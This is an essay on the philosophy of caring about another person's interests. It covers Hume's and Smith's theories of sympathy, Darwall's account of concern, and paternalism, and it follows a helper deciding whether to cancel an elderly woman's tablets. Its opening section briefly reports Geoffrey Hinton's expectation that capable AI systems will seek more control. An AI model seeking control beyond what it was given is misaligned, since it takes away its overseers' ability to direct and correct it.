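# What it is to care about another's interests: philosophical accounts and their use as a goal for machines

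## Caring about a person, serving their interests and obeying them

To care about another person's interests is to want that person's life to go well, for that person's sake. David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about this attitude in the eighteenth century under the name of sympathy, and later writers discuss it in work on altruism, love, welfare and medical ethics. Philosophers disagree about what caring consists of. Some describe it mainly as a feeling, and others as a settled motive, a practised attention to what someone needs, or a bond that makes another's good part of one's own. They also disagree about what a person's interests are, and about what a carer should do when the person wants something that looks bad for them.

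Developers of artificial intelligence face a version of the same question, because a machine that acts on someone's behalf needs a goal, and following that person's instructions is a different goal from serving their good. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants". Fortune (2025) reported that he expects capable systems to seek more control and thinks that trying to dominate them is the wrong response. Carrying out his proposal would require knowing what caring is and how it differs from pleasing people or obeying them.

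### Ana's tablets

Ana is 70 and takes tablets for high blood pressure. The tablets make her dizzy. One morning she tells the helper who runs her errands to cancel the refill.

An obedient helper cancels it because Ana said so. A helper who only wants Ana's thanks also cancels it, since few people thank a helper for arguing about tablets. An observer could not tell the two apart unless Ana liked people who stand up to her, in which case the thanks-seeker would argue and the obedient helper would still cancel.

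A helper who cares about Ana has to weigh her dizziness, which is bad for her now and could lead to a fall, against her high blood pressure, which can harm her without her feeling anything. A lower dose or a different drug might deal with both problems, and Ana may not know that. Or she may know it and be tired of taking tablets. It is also her body, so arguably her decision is final whatever the helper thinks of the medicine.

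### What is good for Ana

A person's interests, or welfare, are what is good *for* that person, as distinct from what is good in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry points out that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, but whether making it was good for the giver remains an open question.

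Welfare also differs from what a person values. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues for this partly from self-sacrifice. If whatever people valued benefited them, nobody could knowingly give up their own good for something they cared about more, except through weakness of will. Yet parents do things for their children that may benefit them only decades after the parents are dead. Darwall also considers a depressed man, who might agree that an evening with friends would be better for him than staying in bed, but ask why that should matter. He is wrong to think himself not worth caring for, but he isn't contradicting himself, so judging that something is good for him must be different from judging that it is worth pursuing.

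Ana might want to stop the tablets so that the money can go to her grandson. That could be a good reason, and it need not concern her own welfare. How much her wishes and her welfare differ depends on whether welfare consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. On any of these theories, the tablets are only a means. A helper who became attached to the refill and lost sight of its purpose would be mistaken about Ana's interests, even if the medicine were excellent.

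### Four things that usually travel together

Wanting someone's good for their sake, promoting it as a means to one's own ends, sharing their feelings and doing what they say can each occur without the others, but they can also occur together. For example, a woman drives her father to the clinic after he asks her for a lift. She wants him to get well for his sake, and also so that she can stop doing his shopping. His nervousness about the appointment has made her a little nervous too. This overlap may be why people so easily take any of the four for caring.

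People can help others out of concern or self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry describes someone too ill to use a theatre ticket who calls the box office so that another person can have the seat. The caller neither gains nor loses anything, and the entry uses the case to show that acting purely for another's sake need not involve sacrifice. A landlord who mends the boiler because burst pipes would be expensive helps the tenant but may not care about the tenant at all. Many acts have both motives. A driver may slow down near playing children out of fear for them and fear of prosecution, and the entry counts this as altruistic as long as concern for the children is among the motives.

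Mixed motives are harmless until they lead to different actions. The helper who wants Ana's thanks may have served her well for years, because people mostly thank those who do them good. With the tablets, what earns Ana's thanks may differ from what is good for her, and this helper will do what earns her thanks.

Psychological egoism is the thesis that everyone always acts ultimately for their own benefit. In an example from *Psychological Egoism* (May 2011), Pam pulls Jim out of a burning office building. The egoist holds that Pam is ultimately after something for herself, whether or not she knows it. One argument for egoism, which doesn't rely on observing anyone, is that all action comes from desire and all desire works like hunger. On this view, a hungry person wants food for the sake of feeling satisfied, and a person who wants a friend to be happy must want that for the same reason.

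The comparison with hunger is the argument's weak point. A parent who saves money so that young children will prosper long after the parent's death wants something that the parent will never experience and cannot be confident of bringing about. The parent may get little satisfaction from saving, and can even give up money that he or she needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument fails, though it describes the experimental evidence on egoism as still in dispute. The reply leaves room for genuine concern but doesn't show that any particular helper has it.

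### Feeling what another feels

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* explains that Hume and Smith had only the word "sympathy", and used it for much of what people now call empathy. The psychologist Edward Titchener brought "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Since then "sympathy" has moved towards meaning something like pity or kindness. It is clearer to keep "sympathy" for the eighteenth-century idea of coming to feel what another feels, or what one would feel in the other's place, and to use "empathy" for sharing or imagining another's state of mind, with or without any wish to help. Darwall uses "sympathetic concern" for feeling for a person in trouble in a way that includes wanting the trouble to end for their sake.

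Psychologists make finer distinctions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry sets out. In emotional contagion, a person catches a feeling from others, as when someone in a panicking crowd starts to panic without realising that the fear came from the people around them. Empathy in the strict sense requires some awareness that the feeling is a response to someone else's situation. In personal distress, another's suffering makes the onlooker feel bad, and the onlooker focuses on their own discomfort. A guest at a child's funeral may, within an hour, catch the general sadness, imagine what the parents are going through, feel sorry for them and resent the lost working day. These reactions are hard to tell apart for the person having them, and early researchers often didn't try to distinguish them.

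Sharing someone's feelings and being concerned for them can each occur without the other. A nurse may see that a patient is in pain and want it to stop, without feeling anything like pain. The encyclopedia allows that a detached recognition of someone's need might be enough for sympathetic concern. Sharing a feeling without concern is probably more familiar. A visitor may take on so much of a friend's grief that she can think only of leaving the room, and for the moment feels no concern for her friend.

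Darwall uses depression to show a further difference between empathy and sympathetic concern. Empathising with a severely depressed woman means imagining how worthless she seems to herself, while feeling sympathetic concern for her means seeing her, and how her life goes, as important. The two can therefore lead to opposite judgments of her, and a helper who had only empathy might come to agree that she is worthless. The risk is milder in Ana's case, where a helper who vividly imagined only the dizziness would be quick to cancel the refill.

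### Doing what someone says

Caring about someone does not require obeying them. A parent who loves a toddler does not let the toddler decide whether to eat broccoli. Darwall holds that a small child's refusal counts only as evidence about the child's good, for instance that being made to eat the broccoli would be upsetting. A person can also obey without caring, like a taxi driver who takes a passenger to the address given and then forgets them.

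Doing what a person says can have several motives, as Ana's thanks-seeking helper shows. Deference is narrower. It means acting on a person's command or choice because it is theirs, whatever one thinks of its effect on their welfare. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, the philosopher Daniel Groll (2012) describes a stroke patient, Bob, who needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands that the risks are small and the benefits large, but he refuses. Groll assumes everyone will agree that the doctor should not operate, even if she thinks the operation would be good for Bob. She may try to change his mind, but she can't override his refusal on the grounds that it will do him no good, because the force of a demand like his doesn't depend on whether following it does good. Factual advice is different, because the stronger the evidence against a claim, the less reason anyone has to believe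 the person making it.

People often feel both concern and deference toward someone, and the two can conflict. A mother thinks her grown son would benefit from her advice but keeps quiet because the matter is his business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her silence as morally motivated but does not call it altruistic, because she respects his privacy even though she expects him to decide badly without her.

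If she had taken the decision out of his hands, she would have acted paternalistically. Paternalism is overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the agent acts only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. Standard examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and doctors who keep a diagnosis from a patient.

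The definition needs "bypassing" to cover cases like one of Groll's, in which Sabina secretly pays down her friend Ernest's debts. It has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might do this, so she isn't acting against any wish of his. Groll still thinks she treats him paternalistically, and this seems right, particularly if she works to keep him from finding out. On Groll's view, the fault is that what Ernest wants does not decide what she does.

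A helper who told Ana that the refill was cancelled but kept it running would clearly be paternalistic. Telling her that a lower dose might stop the dizziness, and asking whether she would like a call to the doctor, leaves the decision to her. John Stuart Mill's famous bridge case lies between these two. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and he shares no language with the people watching. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him go on if he chose. A hard paternalist thinks it can be permissible to stop him even if he knows. Ana and her helper can talk, so the helper can usually find out what she knows without delaying the order for long.

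### The pairs that leave concern out

Self-interested help, shared feeling and obedience can also occur without one another. The owner of a football club may pay for a striker's knee surgery out of self-interest, without sharing the striker's pain. A commuter may be moved to tears by a stranger's phone call and do nothing to help. A haulage firm that sends an exhausted driver home to prevent a crash helps the driver for its own purposes and against the driver's stated wish. A barman who pours another whisky for a customer who has had plenty obeys the customer without doing them any good. Someone driving on a motorway can share a passenger's terror and rightly refuse the passenger's demand to stop in the fast lane. A bank clerk can close a widow's joint account exactly as she asks and feel nothing.

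No single outward sign identifies a caring helper, because tears, compliance and good results can each have a cause other than care. Better evidence comes from what the helper does when acting for the person's good would earn no thanks and would go against both orders and sympathy.

### The main accounts, with Ana's helper

The accounts of caring differ mostly over what has to be going on in the helper. Several of them leave open the separate question of how much weight Ana's order should have.

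Hume and Smith start from sympathy. A helper on Hume's model would come to feel Ana's misery at being dizzy and want to be rid of that feeling. A helper on Smith's model would imagine being in her situation and might fear a stroke, though Ana does not.

The robust concern view holds that to love someone is to be consistently motivated by their good, for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) entry quotes Harry Frankfurt's description of love as primarily a matter of the will, and only secondarily of feelings and opinions. A helper who loved Ana in this way would find out what serves her best and work for it in good moods and bad. The entry also reports Kyla Ebels-Duggan's worry that such a helper might thwart Ana's efforts if it judged them harmful.

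Darwall's rational care theory explains welfare in terms of concern. It holds that what is good for a person is what one should want for them insofar as one cares for them. A helper who followed it would ask what it makes sense to want for Ana, for her sake, and would treat the answer as her good.

Care ethics puts attention and response to need at the centre. A helper who followed it would first ask when the dizziness comes on, perhaps watch Ana get up from her chair, and check a week later whether what they had agreed on was working.

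On the union view, love joins two people's interests, so that the other's good becomes part of one's own. A helper bound to Ana in this way would see her dizziness as a problem for them both. In Robert Nozick's version, the two also pool some of their rights to decide alone, so it would no longer be obvious that cancelling the refill was Ana's decision alone.

Economists formalize a similar idea as linked utilities, where one agent's welfare depends in part on another's. The helper would be somewhat worse off whenever Ana was, and would take this into account when deciding about the refill. The stronger the link, the more trouble the helper would take. With a weak link, the helper might well cancel the refill just to avoid a phone call to the doctor.

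## Hume and Smith on sympathy

Hume and Smith both thought that people could not make moral judgments without a capacity to feel what others feel. In *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord distinguishes sympathy's role in getting people to act for one another from its role in letting them approve and disapprove. Hume thought sympathy works by a feeling passing from one person to another, whereas Smith thought an observer imagines being in the other person's situation and has a feeling about it, whether or not the other person does.

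### How a feeling passes between people

In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume explains sympathy using the distinction between impressions and ideas that he draws on throughout the book. Impressions are experiences, such as a pain or a fit of anger, and ideas are the fainter copies of them that people use in thinking. Hume holds that the two differ only in "force and vivacity", so for him the thought of grief is a weak version of grief and would become actual grief if something made it lively enough.

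Suppose a woman comes home and finds her brother at the table with red eyes. She can't observe his grief directly, so she infers it from its effects on his face and voice. An observer can also infer a feeling from its causes. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume writes that if he attended a terrible operation, the sight of the bandages and heated irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon began. Either way, the observer at first has only an idea of the feeling, and takes the feeling to belong to someone else.

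The next step depends on her relation to her brother. Hume thinks that everyone has a constant and extremely vivid awareness of themselves, and that some of this vividness spreads to whatever they connect with themselves. All human beings resemble one another in body and mind, so there is always some connection. It is stronger between people who share a country, language or character, who are near each other, who have known each other for a long time, or who are related by family, which Hume counts as a kind of causation. When the idea of grief becomes vivid enough, it turns into "the very passion itself", and the sister grieves as well, though the process seems to her to happen at once.

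As evidence that relations affect sympathy, Hume cites people from good families who have lost their money. They often move away and do humble work among strangers, although the strangers may look down on them as much as their relatives would have. Hume's explanation is that their relatives are now far away and their new neighbours are not related to them. Each group has only one strong connection with the newcomers, so the two kinds of contempt don't combine into what they would feel if their relatives lived next door. A simpler explanation, which Hume partly supplies himself, is that the strangers don't know how far the newcomers have fallen.

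The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions* describes sympathy in Hume's sense as a causal mechanism. It is not itself a kind feeling, and it can transmit anger and opinions as well as sorrow. Hume uses it to explain why people of the same nation have similar tempers. The feeling can also change as it passes between people, as when other people's admiration makes the person they admire feel proud.

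Few philosophers would now accept that thinking about a pain is having a faint pain. Sayre-McCord calls the view implausible but argues that Hume's moral theory can do without it. The theory needs only that ideas of other people's pleasures and pains regularly cause pleasure and pain in us. This repair is sensible, but Hume then needs another way to say which of those effects are sympathy. Someone might realise that a man is angry, foresee that he will be difficult, and get a headache. Sayre-McCord rightly says that this is not sympathy, because the person with the headache has not entered into the man's anger.

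Hume's account also faces a difficulty about the self. Sympathy draws its force from a vivid awareness of oneself, but earlier in the *Treatise* Hume argued that nobody has a simple idea of a self, only of a bundle of perceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he distinguishes the self as it figures in thought from the self as it figures in the passions, and suggests that feelings such as pride help to form the second.

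### Taking pleasure in someone's misery

Hume argues that knowing someone is suffering can make an observer feel better. People judge most things by comparison, he says, much as the same water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a hot one. Another person's misery can make one's own life seem happier, and Hume calls the resulting pleasure "a kind of pity reverst". He uses it to explain malice, which he defines as an unprovoked wish to harm someone for the pleasure of the comparison.

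Hume holds that sympathy makes another person's suffering painful to us, while comparing it with our own situation makes it pleasant. Which effect is stronger depends on how vivid the suffering is to us. He imagines standing safely on land and trying to enjoy his safety by thinking of people at sea in a storm. The thought alone gives him little pleasure. Seeing a ship in danger in the distance would give him much more. But if the ship came close enough for him to see the terror on people's faces and hear friends saying goodbye, he would feel compassion instead. Hume writes that "no man has so savage a heart" as to enjoy that, though the crowds at public executions in his century suggest this was optimistic.

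Ana's neighbour, who is the same age and takes no tablets, might feel rather fit after hearing about Ana's dizziness, even if she doesn't dislike Ana. Her idea of Ana's trouble is moderately clear, which on Hume's theory is roughly how clear it must be for her to compare Ana's condition with her own.

### Changing places

Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), starts from the fact that nobody experiences anyone else's feelings. Even when a brother is on the rack, our senses cannot "carry us beyond our own person". But we can imagine being in his place and suffering what he suffers, and this produces a weaker version of what we would feel there. Smith points to people who draw back their own leg when they see a blow about to land on someone else's, and crowds who twist and balance as they watch a dancer on a slack rope.

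Smith accepts that a smile or a sad face can affect people immediately. He thinks they do so by suggesting that something good or bad has happened, and that the effect is slight until people know what. On his account, the woman who finds her brother in tears is uneasy at first and mainly wants to ask what is wrong. Anger is a clearer example, because a man shouting in the street doesn't usually make bystanders angry with his enemies. They don't know what provoked him, but they can see the danger to the people he is shouting at, so they take those people's side. Hume's mechanism alone doesn't obviously explain why anger spreads less easily than grief.

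According to the account of Smith's life on Econlib, the Scottish judge and philosopher Lord Kames argued that screams and tears excite pity directly, and that imagining oneself in the sufferer's place instead produces satisfaction at being free of the trouble. This is close to Hume's principle of comparison. Smith could reply from his own observation that the thought of one's own safety keeps intruding and makes sympathy weaker than the original feeling. The satisfaction Kames describes seems to come from noticing that one is not in the other's place, so it interrupts the imagining more than it results from it.

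Smith describes two ways of imagining oneself in another person's place. Sayre-McCord quotes a passage from late in the book on condoling with a man who has lost his only son. Smith writes that "I consider what I should suffer, if I was really you", and that he changes "persons and characters" as well as circumstances. In other cases the observer keeps his own mind and imagines only being in the other person's situation, which can give the opposite result.

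### People who are content with a bad situation

Smith describes a man who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, unaware that anything is wrong. Onlookers pity him deeply, but they can't have caught the feeling from him. Smith says they imagine being in his state while still viewing it with their "present reason and judgment", which he concedes may be impossible. He explains pity for the dead in the same way.

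Hume also observes that people pity a man more when he bears a misfortune calmly, and that historians think a captive infant prince especially pitiable because the child doesn't understand his position. He explains that such misfortunes usually bring sorrow, so the imagination supplies the sorrow even where there is none. He calls this sympathy "partial" because it responds to only one side of the case, and he says that attending to the other side would destroy the feeling. Smith, by contrast, treats the reaction as sympathy working in the ordinary way.

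In many cases this difference has no practical effect. Suppose Ana has stopped her tablets, feels much better and is singing in the kitchen. A helper on Hume's model will catch some of her good mood. But Hume says we can also sympathize with pains that have not happened yet. If he saw a stranger asleep in a field and about to be trampled by horses, he would "immediately run to his assistance". A helper who vividly pictured Ana after a stroke could be moved in the same way. A helper on Smith's model would fear the stroke whatever Ana's mood. Both helpers would probably talk to her about the risk.

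Hume's and Smith's accounts differ when the person being wronged feels no distress, now or later. An old man with advanced dementia is warm, well fed and cheerful, and his nephew is quietly spending his savings. There is enough money to last, and the old man will never find out. On Hume's model, a helper may feel sorry for him from habit, but he has no suffering for the helper to share. On Smith's model, the helper imagines being robbed by a nephew and resents it on the old man's behalf. Most people would probably side with Smith. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain affect welfare would say that the nephew has wronged the old man without making the old man's life worse.

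Smith's examples show how imagining ourselves in another's place can mislead us. People pity the dead for lying in a cold grave without sunlight or company, although none of this can trouble them. Smith calls this an "illusion of the imagination" and says it comes from lodging our own living souls in their bodies. A mother listening to her sick baby adds her own fear of what may follow to her idea of its suffering, while the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. Her fear might be well founded, since the illness could be serious, but how strongly she feels it is a poor guide to how much the baby is suffering.

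If a monk likes his bare cell, a helper who imagines living there with the helper's own tastes will wrongly pity him. The pity disappears if the helper imagines having the monk's tastes too. But this second method also removes the helper's pity for a wife who has lived with a bully for so long that she no longer expects anything better, and so leaves her without help. To pity the wife but not the monk, the helper needs some view about which parts of a person's outlook to keep when imagining being that person, and Smith's theory of sympathy does not contain one.

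### Correcting for distance

People feel more for those near them, and both Hume and Smith had to explain why moral judgment doesn't simply follow this pattern. Hume raises an objection to his own account. Sympathy is stronger for acquaintances than for strangers, and for countrymen than for foreigners, yet people approve equally of "the same moral qualities in China as in England", so approval seems not to come from sympathy.

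Hume's answer is that people correct for their position. Their positions differ and change, so if each person judged only from his own, people would contradict one another and themselves. To avoid this, "we fix on some steady and general points of view". An observer who does so sets aside his own interests and considers how someone's character affects that person and those who deal with him. Hume compares this with judging a beautiful face from twenty paces. It gives less pleasure than it would close up, but nobody calls it less beautiful for that reason. Similarly, a hard-working servant may inspire more affection than Marcus Brutus, known only from history, but people don't conclude that the servant is the better man.

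The correction also covers luck. A generous man in a dungeon cannot help anyone, so he has no beneficiaries for us to sympathize with. Hume still counts him as virtuous ("Virtue in rags is still virtue") because a character like his usually does good.

Critics object that sympathy can't produce impartiality because it depends on nearness and resemblance. It can't do so alone, and Hume doesn't claim that it can. But someone who reads about a distant famine can know that she is less upset than she would be if she were there, and allow for the difference. The same reflection could lead her to value a stranger's good character as much as it deserves. I think this largely answers the objection as it applies to moral *judgment*.

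Hume's general point of view is not fully impartial. It makes observers agree, but they can agree while all leaving out the same people. Sayre-McCord cites Hume's remark in a later book that people judge a statesman by what he does for his own country, "without regard to the prejudice which he brings on its enemies". Two observers could follow Hume's method perfectly without considering the deaths on the other side.

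The charge is strongest when applied to what moves people to act. Hume admits that passions "do not always follow our corrections", and that people may correct only their language when their feelings resist change. He says the interests people feel more faintly but share more widely balance self-interest "even in practice", but he gives little reason to expect this. A helper who had corrected their judgments but not their feelings would agree that a stranger's fall is as bad as Ana's but still go to help Ana.

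Smith explained what motivates the correction. On Sayre-McCord's reading, Smith begins with people discovering that others judge them as freely as they judge others. They come to want both to be praised and to deserve it. A man applauded for something he didn't do gets no real satisfaction from it. He would be satisfied to know that an impartial spectator who had all the facts would approve. When his interests conflict with someone else's, he has to look at both sets of interests "with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either person.

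In Smith's best-known illustration, from later in the book, a humane European hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. He would express sincere sorrow and then go back to his business, but he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Still, he would be horrified at sacrificing all those lives to save the finger. Smith thinks that sympathy with distant strangers is too weak to explain this. His conscience restrains him, as an imagined spectator in front of whom he would be ashamed. Smith therefore explains better than Hume how impartial judgment can affect conduct, although on his account the motive is partly a concern to be a certain kind of person.

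How good the standard is depends on how good the spectator is. Sayre-McCord points out that on Smith's theory the spectator would automatically approve of his own reactions, because for Smith, approving of a feeling is observing that one shares it. His approval of them therefore can't show that the standard is good. Sayre-McCord suggests asking instead whether the spectator would approve of people's relying on him when they make moral judgments, since the answer to that could be no. Sayre-McCord thinks Smith's theory may well pass this test, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

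Another drawback of the impartial spectator, for a carer, is that he would disapprove if Ana made more fuss about her dizziness than he could go along with, even though her disproportionate distress might be exactly what she needs help with. Smith says that sufferers who want sympathy have to lower their feelings to a level other people can share, and that people call grief beyond that level weakness. He allows elsewhere that people can be concerned for someone whose grief they think excessive, which suggests that he too saw that people can feel concern without full sympathy.

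### Hume's objection about the hospital

Hume read Smith's book and wrote to him in July 1759. Smith had said that people always take pleasure in finding that they share a feeling, and that this pleasure is part of approval. Hume replied that sympathy with pain is itself painful, and joked that if all sympathy were agreeable, a hospital would be more entertaining than a ball.

Smith answered by separating two feelings, in a passage that Sayre-McCord quotes. The first is the spectator's sympathetic feeling, which may be pleasant or unpleasant, depending on the other person's feeling that it copies. The second arises when the spectator notices "the perfect coincidence" between the two people's feelings, and it is "always agreeable and delightful". A friend at a bedside can therefore share the patient's sadness and also take some comfort in sharing it. Muller (2016) finds four objections to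 Smith's account in Hume's letter and argues that Smith can answer them all.

I think Smith is more convincing than Hume on this objection. Sayre-McCord calls Smith's reply reasonable, and there is everyday evidence for the second feeling, the pleasure of agreement. Smith notes that people who tell a friend about their troubles weep more as they talk but are still relieved, that a man is mortified when nobody laughs at his joke, and that someone tired of a book can enjoy it again by reading it to a companion. His claim that agreement is always pleasant is harder to defend. Parents who share the same grief for a child may find nothing delightful in the agreement, and Smith would have to say that their sorrow keeps them from noticing the pleasure, which would be difficult to check.

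The reply also weakens the connection between sympathy and help. The pleasure comes from the match between two people's feelings, so it doesn't require either of them to feel better. Two colleagues who complain about their boss every lunchtime may enjoy agreeing for years, even though one of them could perhaps have found the other a better job.

### From sharing a feeling to wanting to help

Hume says that sympathy can fail to produce help. A badly designed house displeases him because he sympathizes with its owner's inconvenience, but he writes, "I may refuse to give a shilling towards the rebuilding of it". A feeling that stays in the imagination can influence his taste without affecting what he does.

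Hume thinks that love brings with it a desire for the loved person's happiness only because human nature happens to be arranged that way. He sees "no contradiction" in supposing a creature whose love comes with a desire to cause misery. If he is right, showing that a being has some warm feeling towards others is not enough to show that it wants them to do well.

Pity is harder for Hume to explain. Sharing someone's pain is unpleasant, and he says elsewhere in his theory that people come to dislike those who cause them unpleasant feelings. By that rule, visiting a sick friend should make people dislike the friend. It sometimes does, but Hume has to explain why it often has the opposite effect.

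Hume's solution is that a passion's character depends on its whole direction, not only on how it feels at the moment. Benevolence includes pleasure at another's pleasure and pain at their pain, and it leads to wanting them happy. When sympathy with someone's misery is strong, Hume says, it spreads from their present pain to everything else about them, including what may happen to them later. The observer then feels for their good fortune as well as their bad. This "double sympathy" has the same direction as benevolence, so it produces benevolence, however painful it was at first. When sympathy is weak, the observer feels only the unpleasantness, and so feels contempt.

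Hume supports this by comparing degrees of poverty. People often feel contempt for a moderately poor man but compassion for a beggar in terrible distress. Travellers look down on the people who live in barren countryside, but when they see a city in ashes, they wish its inhabitants well. Suffering can also be too extreme to produce this goodwill. Someone watching a man tortured on the rack is too overcome with horror to think about the man's good.

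Hume also observes that two merchants who become partners share each other's gains and losses and grow fond of each other, while two tradesmen in a town with work for only one come to hate each other. He infers that anything that makes a person rejoice and suffer along with another tends to produce goodwill, even if the shared feeling starts from self-interest.

Hume's account of double sympathy tries to explain how sharing someone's feelings leads to caring about them, and it does this better than the usual summary of Hume would suggest. It predicts that concern will be weakest when people have only a faint sense of someone's trouble, and that more detail will increase concern until it overwhelms them. But it doesn't settle whose relief the observer wants. A man who shares a stranger's pain can end his own share of it by helping or by walking away. Hume would say that an observer with the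 full double sympathy wants the stranger to prosper and would still want this after walking away. Daniel Batson's psychology experiments tested whether people really help for that reason, and Darwall uses the example of a depressed woman to distinguish sharing a state from caring about the person in it.

Smith does less to explain how sympathy leads to helping, perhaps because he doesn't think he has to. He opens his book by claiming that human nature contains principles that make other people's happiness "necessary" to a person who gains nothing from it but the pleasure of seeing it, so the willingness to help is largely there from the start. He then uses sympathy to explain what people feel for each other and when they approve of each other.

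### The case against relying on empathy

Two recent critics think that people who want to treat others well should rely less on shared feeling. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in *Against Empathy* (2011) that moral judgment doesn't need empathy. People condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim to empathise with, and they can be angry about an injustice done to themselves. He also thinks that empathy motivates people weakly compared with anger or guilt, and that it favours people who are nearby, attractive or similar to oneself.

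The psychologist Paul Bloom made a related case in *Against Empathy: The Case for Rational Compassion* (2016). He uses "empathy" to mean feeling what one thinks another person feels, and he compares it to a spotlight that picks out one child who has fallen down a well and leaves thousands of others in the dark. It also doesn't make a hundred deaths feel a hundred times as bad as one. It can even make people cruel, because sharing a victim's suffering makes them want to punish whoever they blame for it. Bloom thinks people should rely instead on compassion, which he defines as wanting others to do well without taking on their pain, and on reasoning about how to help them.

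Hume had already described most of these faults. He said that sympathy weakens with distance and favours those who resemble us, and that the more we pity a victim, the more we hate whoever caused the misfortune. His defenders can first reply that a feeling with known biases is still useful to someone who corrects for them. Bloom can answer that the value then comes from the correction. This seems right for public policy, where officials choosing between two vaccines have little use for sympathy. It is less convincing about how people come to care. If Hume is right, people often come to care about a stranger's future through a vivid sense of that stranger's suffering, and those who now manage on calm compassion may have acquired it that way. How people come to care is a question about human development, which neither side can settle by argument.

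Another reply is that people have some control over whom they empathize with. The psychologist Jamil Zaki has argued that people often seek out or avoid empathy for their own reasons, as when someone changes the channel during a charity appeal. If so, the narrowness Bloom complains about is partly the result of choices that people could make differently.

Bloom's argument also applies less to Smith's kind of sympathy than to Hume's. He accepts that understanding what is going on in other people's heads is useful, but points out that con men and bullies are good at it too. Imagining what it would be like to climb Ana's stairs while dizzy could teach a helper something useful, even if the helper felt calm throughout. But that knowledge would not protect Ana from a helper who wished her harm.

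Much of the complaint about bias concerns how to divide help among many people, but the problem can also arise when someone looks after just one, because some parts of a person's life are easier to feel than others. A physiotherapist can share her patient's pain during an exercise, but there is not yet any feeling for her to share from his walking without a stick next spring. If she went by shared feeling alone, she would stop the exercise too early.

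## Concern for a person for that person's own sake

Hume left it unclear whether a sympathetic observer who helps wants to relieve the sufferer's distress or his own. Egoists think the observer always wants some benefit for himself. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), by the psychologist Daniel Batson, quotes the French aphorist La Rochefoucauld, who wrote that even the most disinterested love is "after all, but a kind of bargain" from which our self-love hopes to gain.

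### Butler's reply to the egoist

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the classic reply in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He distinguished self-love, a general wish for one's own happiness, from particular desires such as hunger, which is a desire for food. Eating is pleasant because the eater wanted food, and Butler pointed out that swallowing a stone gives nobody the same pleasure. The pleasure depends on an earlier desire for the thing itself, so the pleasure can't be what that desire was for.

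Benevolence works the same way. Suppose a woman is delighted that her friend's biopsy is clear. Butler would say that the news delights her because she wanted her friend to be well. The egoist says that she was after the delight, but on Butler's view the news would have meant nothing to her if she had been indifferent to her friend. He added that self-love can't make anyone happy by itself, because happiness comes from getting things one wants, and a person who wanted only to be happy would have nothing to enjoy.

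Butler's principle answers a common argument for egoism, that people who enjoy helping must be helping for the enjoyment, but it doesn't refute egoism. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson objected in *Unto Others* (1998) that a desire for food can come before the pleasure of eating and still exist only because the person wants pleasure and thinks food will provide it. Some pleasures need no earlier desire. The smell of a lime tree in flower can please a passer-by who wasn't hoping for it. The principle fits the biopsy case better, since it is hard to see why the result would please someone who didn't already care how her friend was. But the egoist can still say that she wants her friend to be healthy only as a means to something else, and an argument about desire in general can't show whether that is true of her.

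### Feeling with someone and feeling for them

Darwall carefully distinguishes genuine concern for a person from the states that resemble it. When a man called Tom loses his job, people at nearby desks may catch his gloom by contagion, without knowing its cause. A colleague who does know the cause imagines opening the dismissal letter herself, which Darwall calls projective empathy. Like Tom, she is thinking about the letter and the mortgage, and not particularly about Tom. In what Darwall calls proto-sympathetic empathy, she turns her attention to Tom and to what losing the job is like for him.

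Even then she may want nothing for Tom, since a rival enjoying his downfall would need the same kind of empathy to know how it felt. Sympathetic concern does include wanting something for him, and Darwall says that people feel it from the standpoint of someone who cares about the sufferer, not from the sufferer's own. So Tom's sister can worry about him on an evening when he is too drunk to worry about himself.

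Darwall thinks that caring about someone involves more than wanting that person's welfare for its own sake. He borrows John Stuart Mill's observation that people who first want money for what it buys can come to want it for itself, because they have long associated it with other things they want. A desire for someone's welfare could arise in the same way, or on a whim. Suppose a financial adviser earned a bonus for twenty years whenever a certain client prospered, and he still wants her to prosper now that the bonus has ended. He wants this for its own sake, but he might still have no concern for *her*.

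Darwall's evidence for the difference comes from the emotions. If the client became seriously ill, the adviser would be disappointed or frustrated, as people are when they don't get what they want. Someone who cared about her would be sad on her behalf, and an unsatisfied desire doesn't by itself explain that sadness. Darwall also notes that we explain the desire by the caring and never the other way round. We say, for example, that a man wants his sister to recover because he cares about her.

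In *Love as a Moral Emotion*, David Velleman (1999) similarly distinguishes satisfying a person's wish from doing so for her sake. A stranger gives an elderly woman his seat on the bus because she obviously wants to sit down. After her death, her son goes to a religious service because she would have wished it. Both act to satisfy a wish of hers, but the stranger may simply be in the habit of deferring to elderly ladies. The son acts for her sake because his attitude to her is what makes him want to fulfil her wish.

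A philosopher who thinks caring consists entirely of desires could reply that the adviser has too few of them. If he also wanted to hear how his client was, noticed when she looked tired and lay awake when she was in hospital, it would be less clear that anything was missing. Darwall has no definition of care to answer this with. He holds that care is a natural psychological kind, which people can recognize and refer to without defining it, and he relies on research into empathy and sympathy to show that it exists. His argument at least shows that a single desire for someone's welfare, however sincere, isn't enough.

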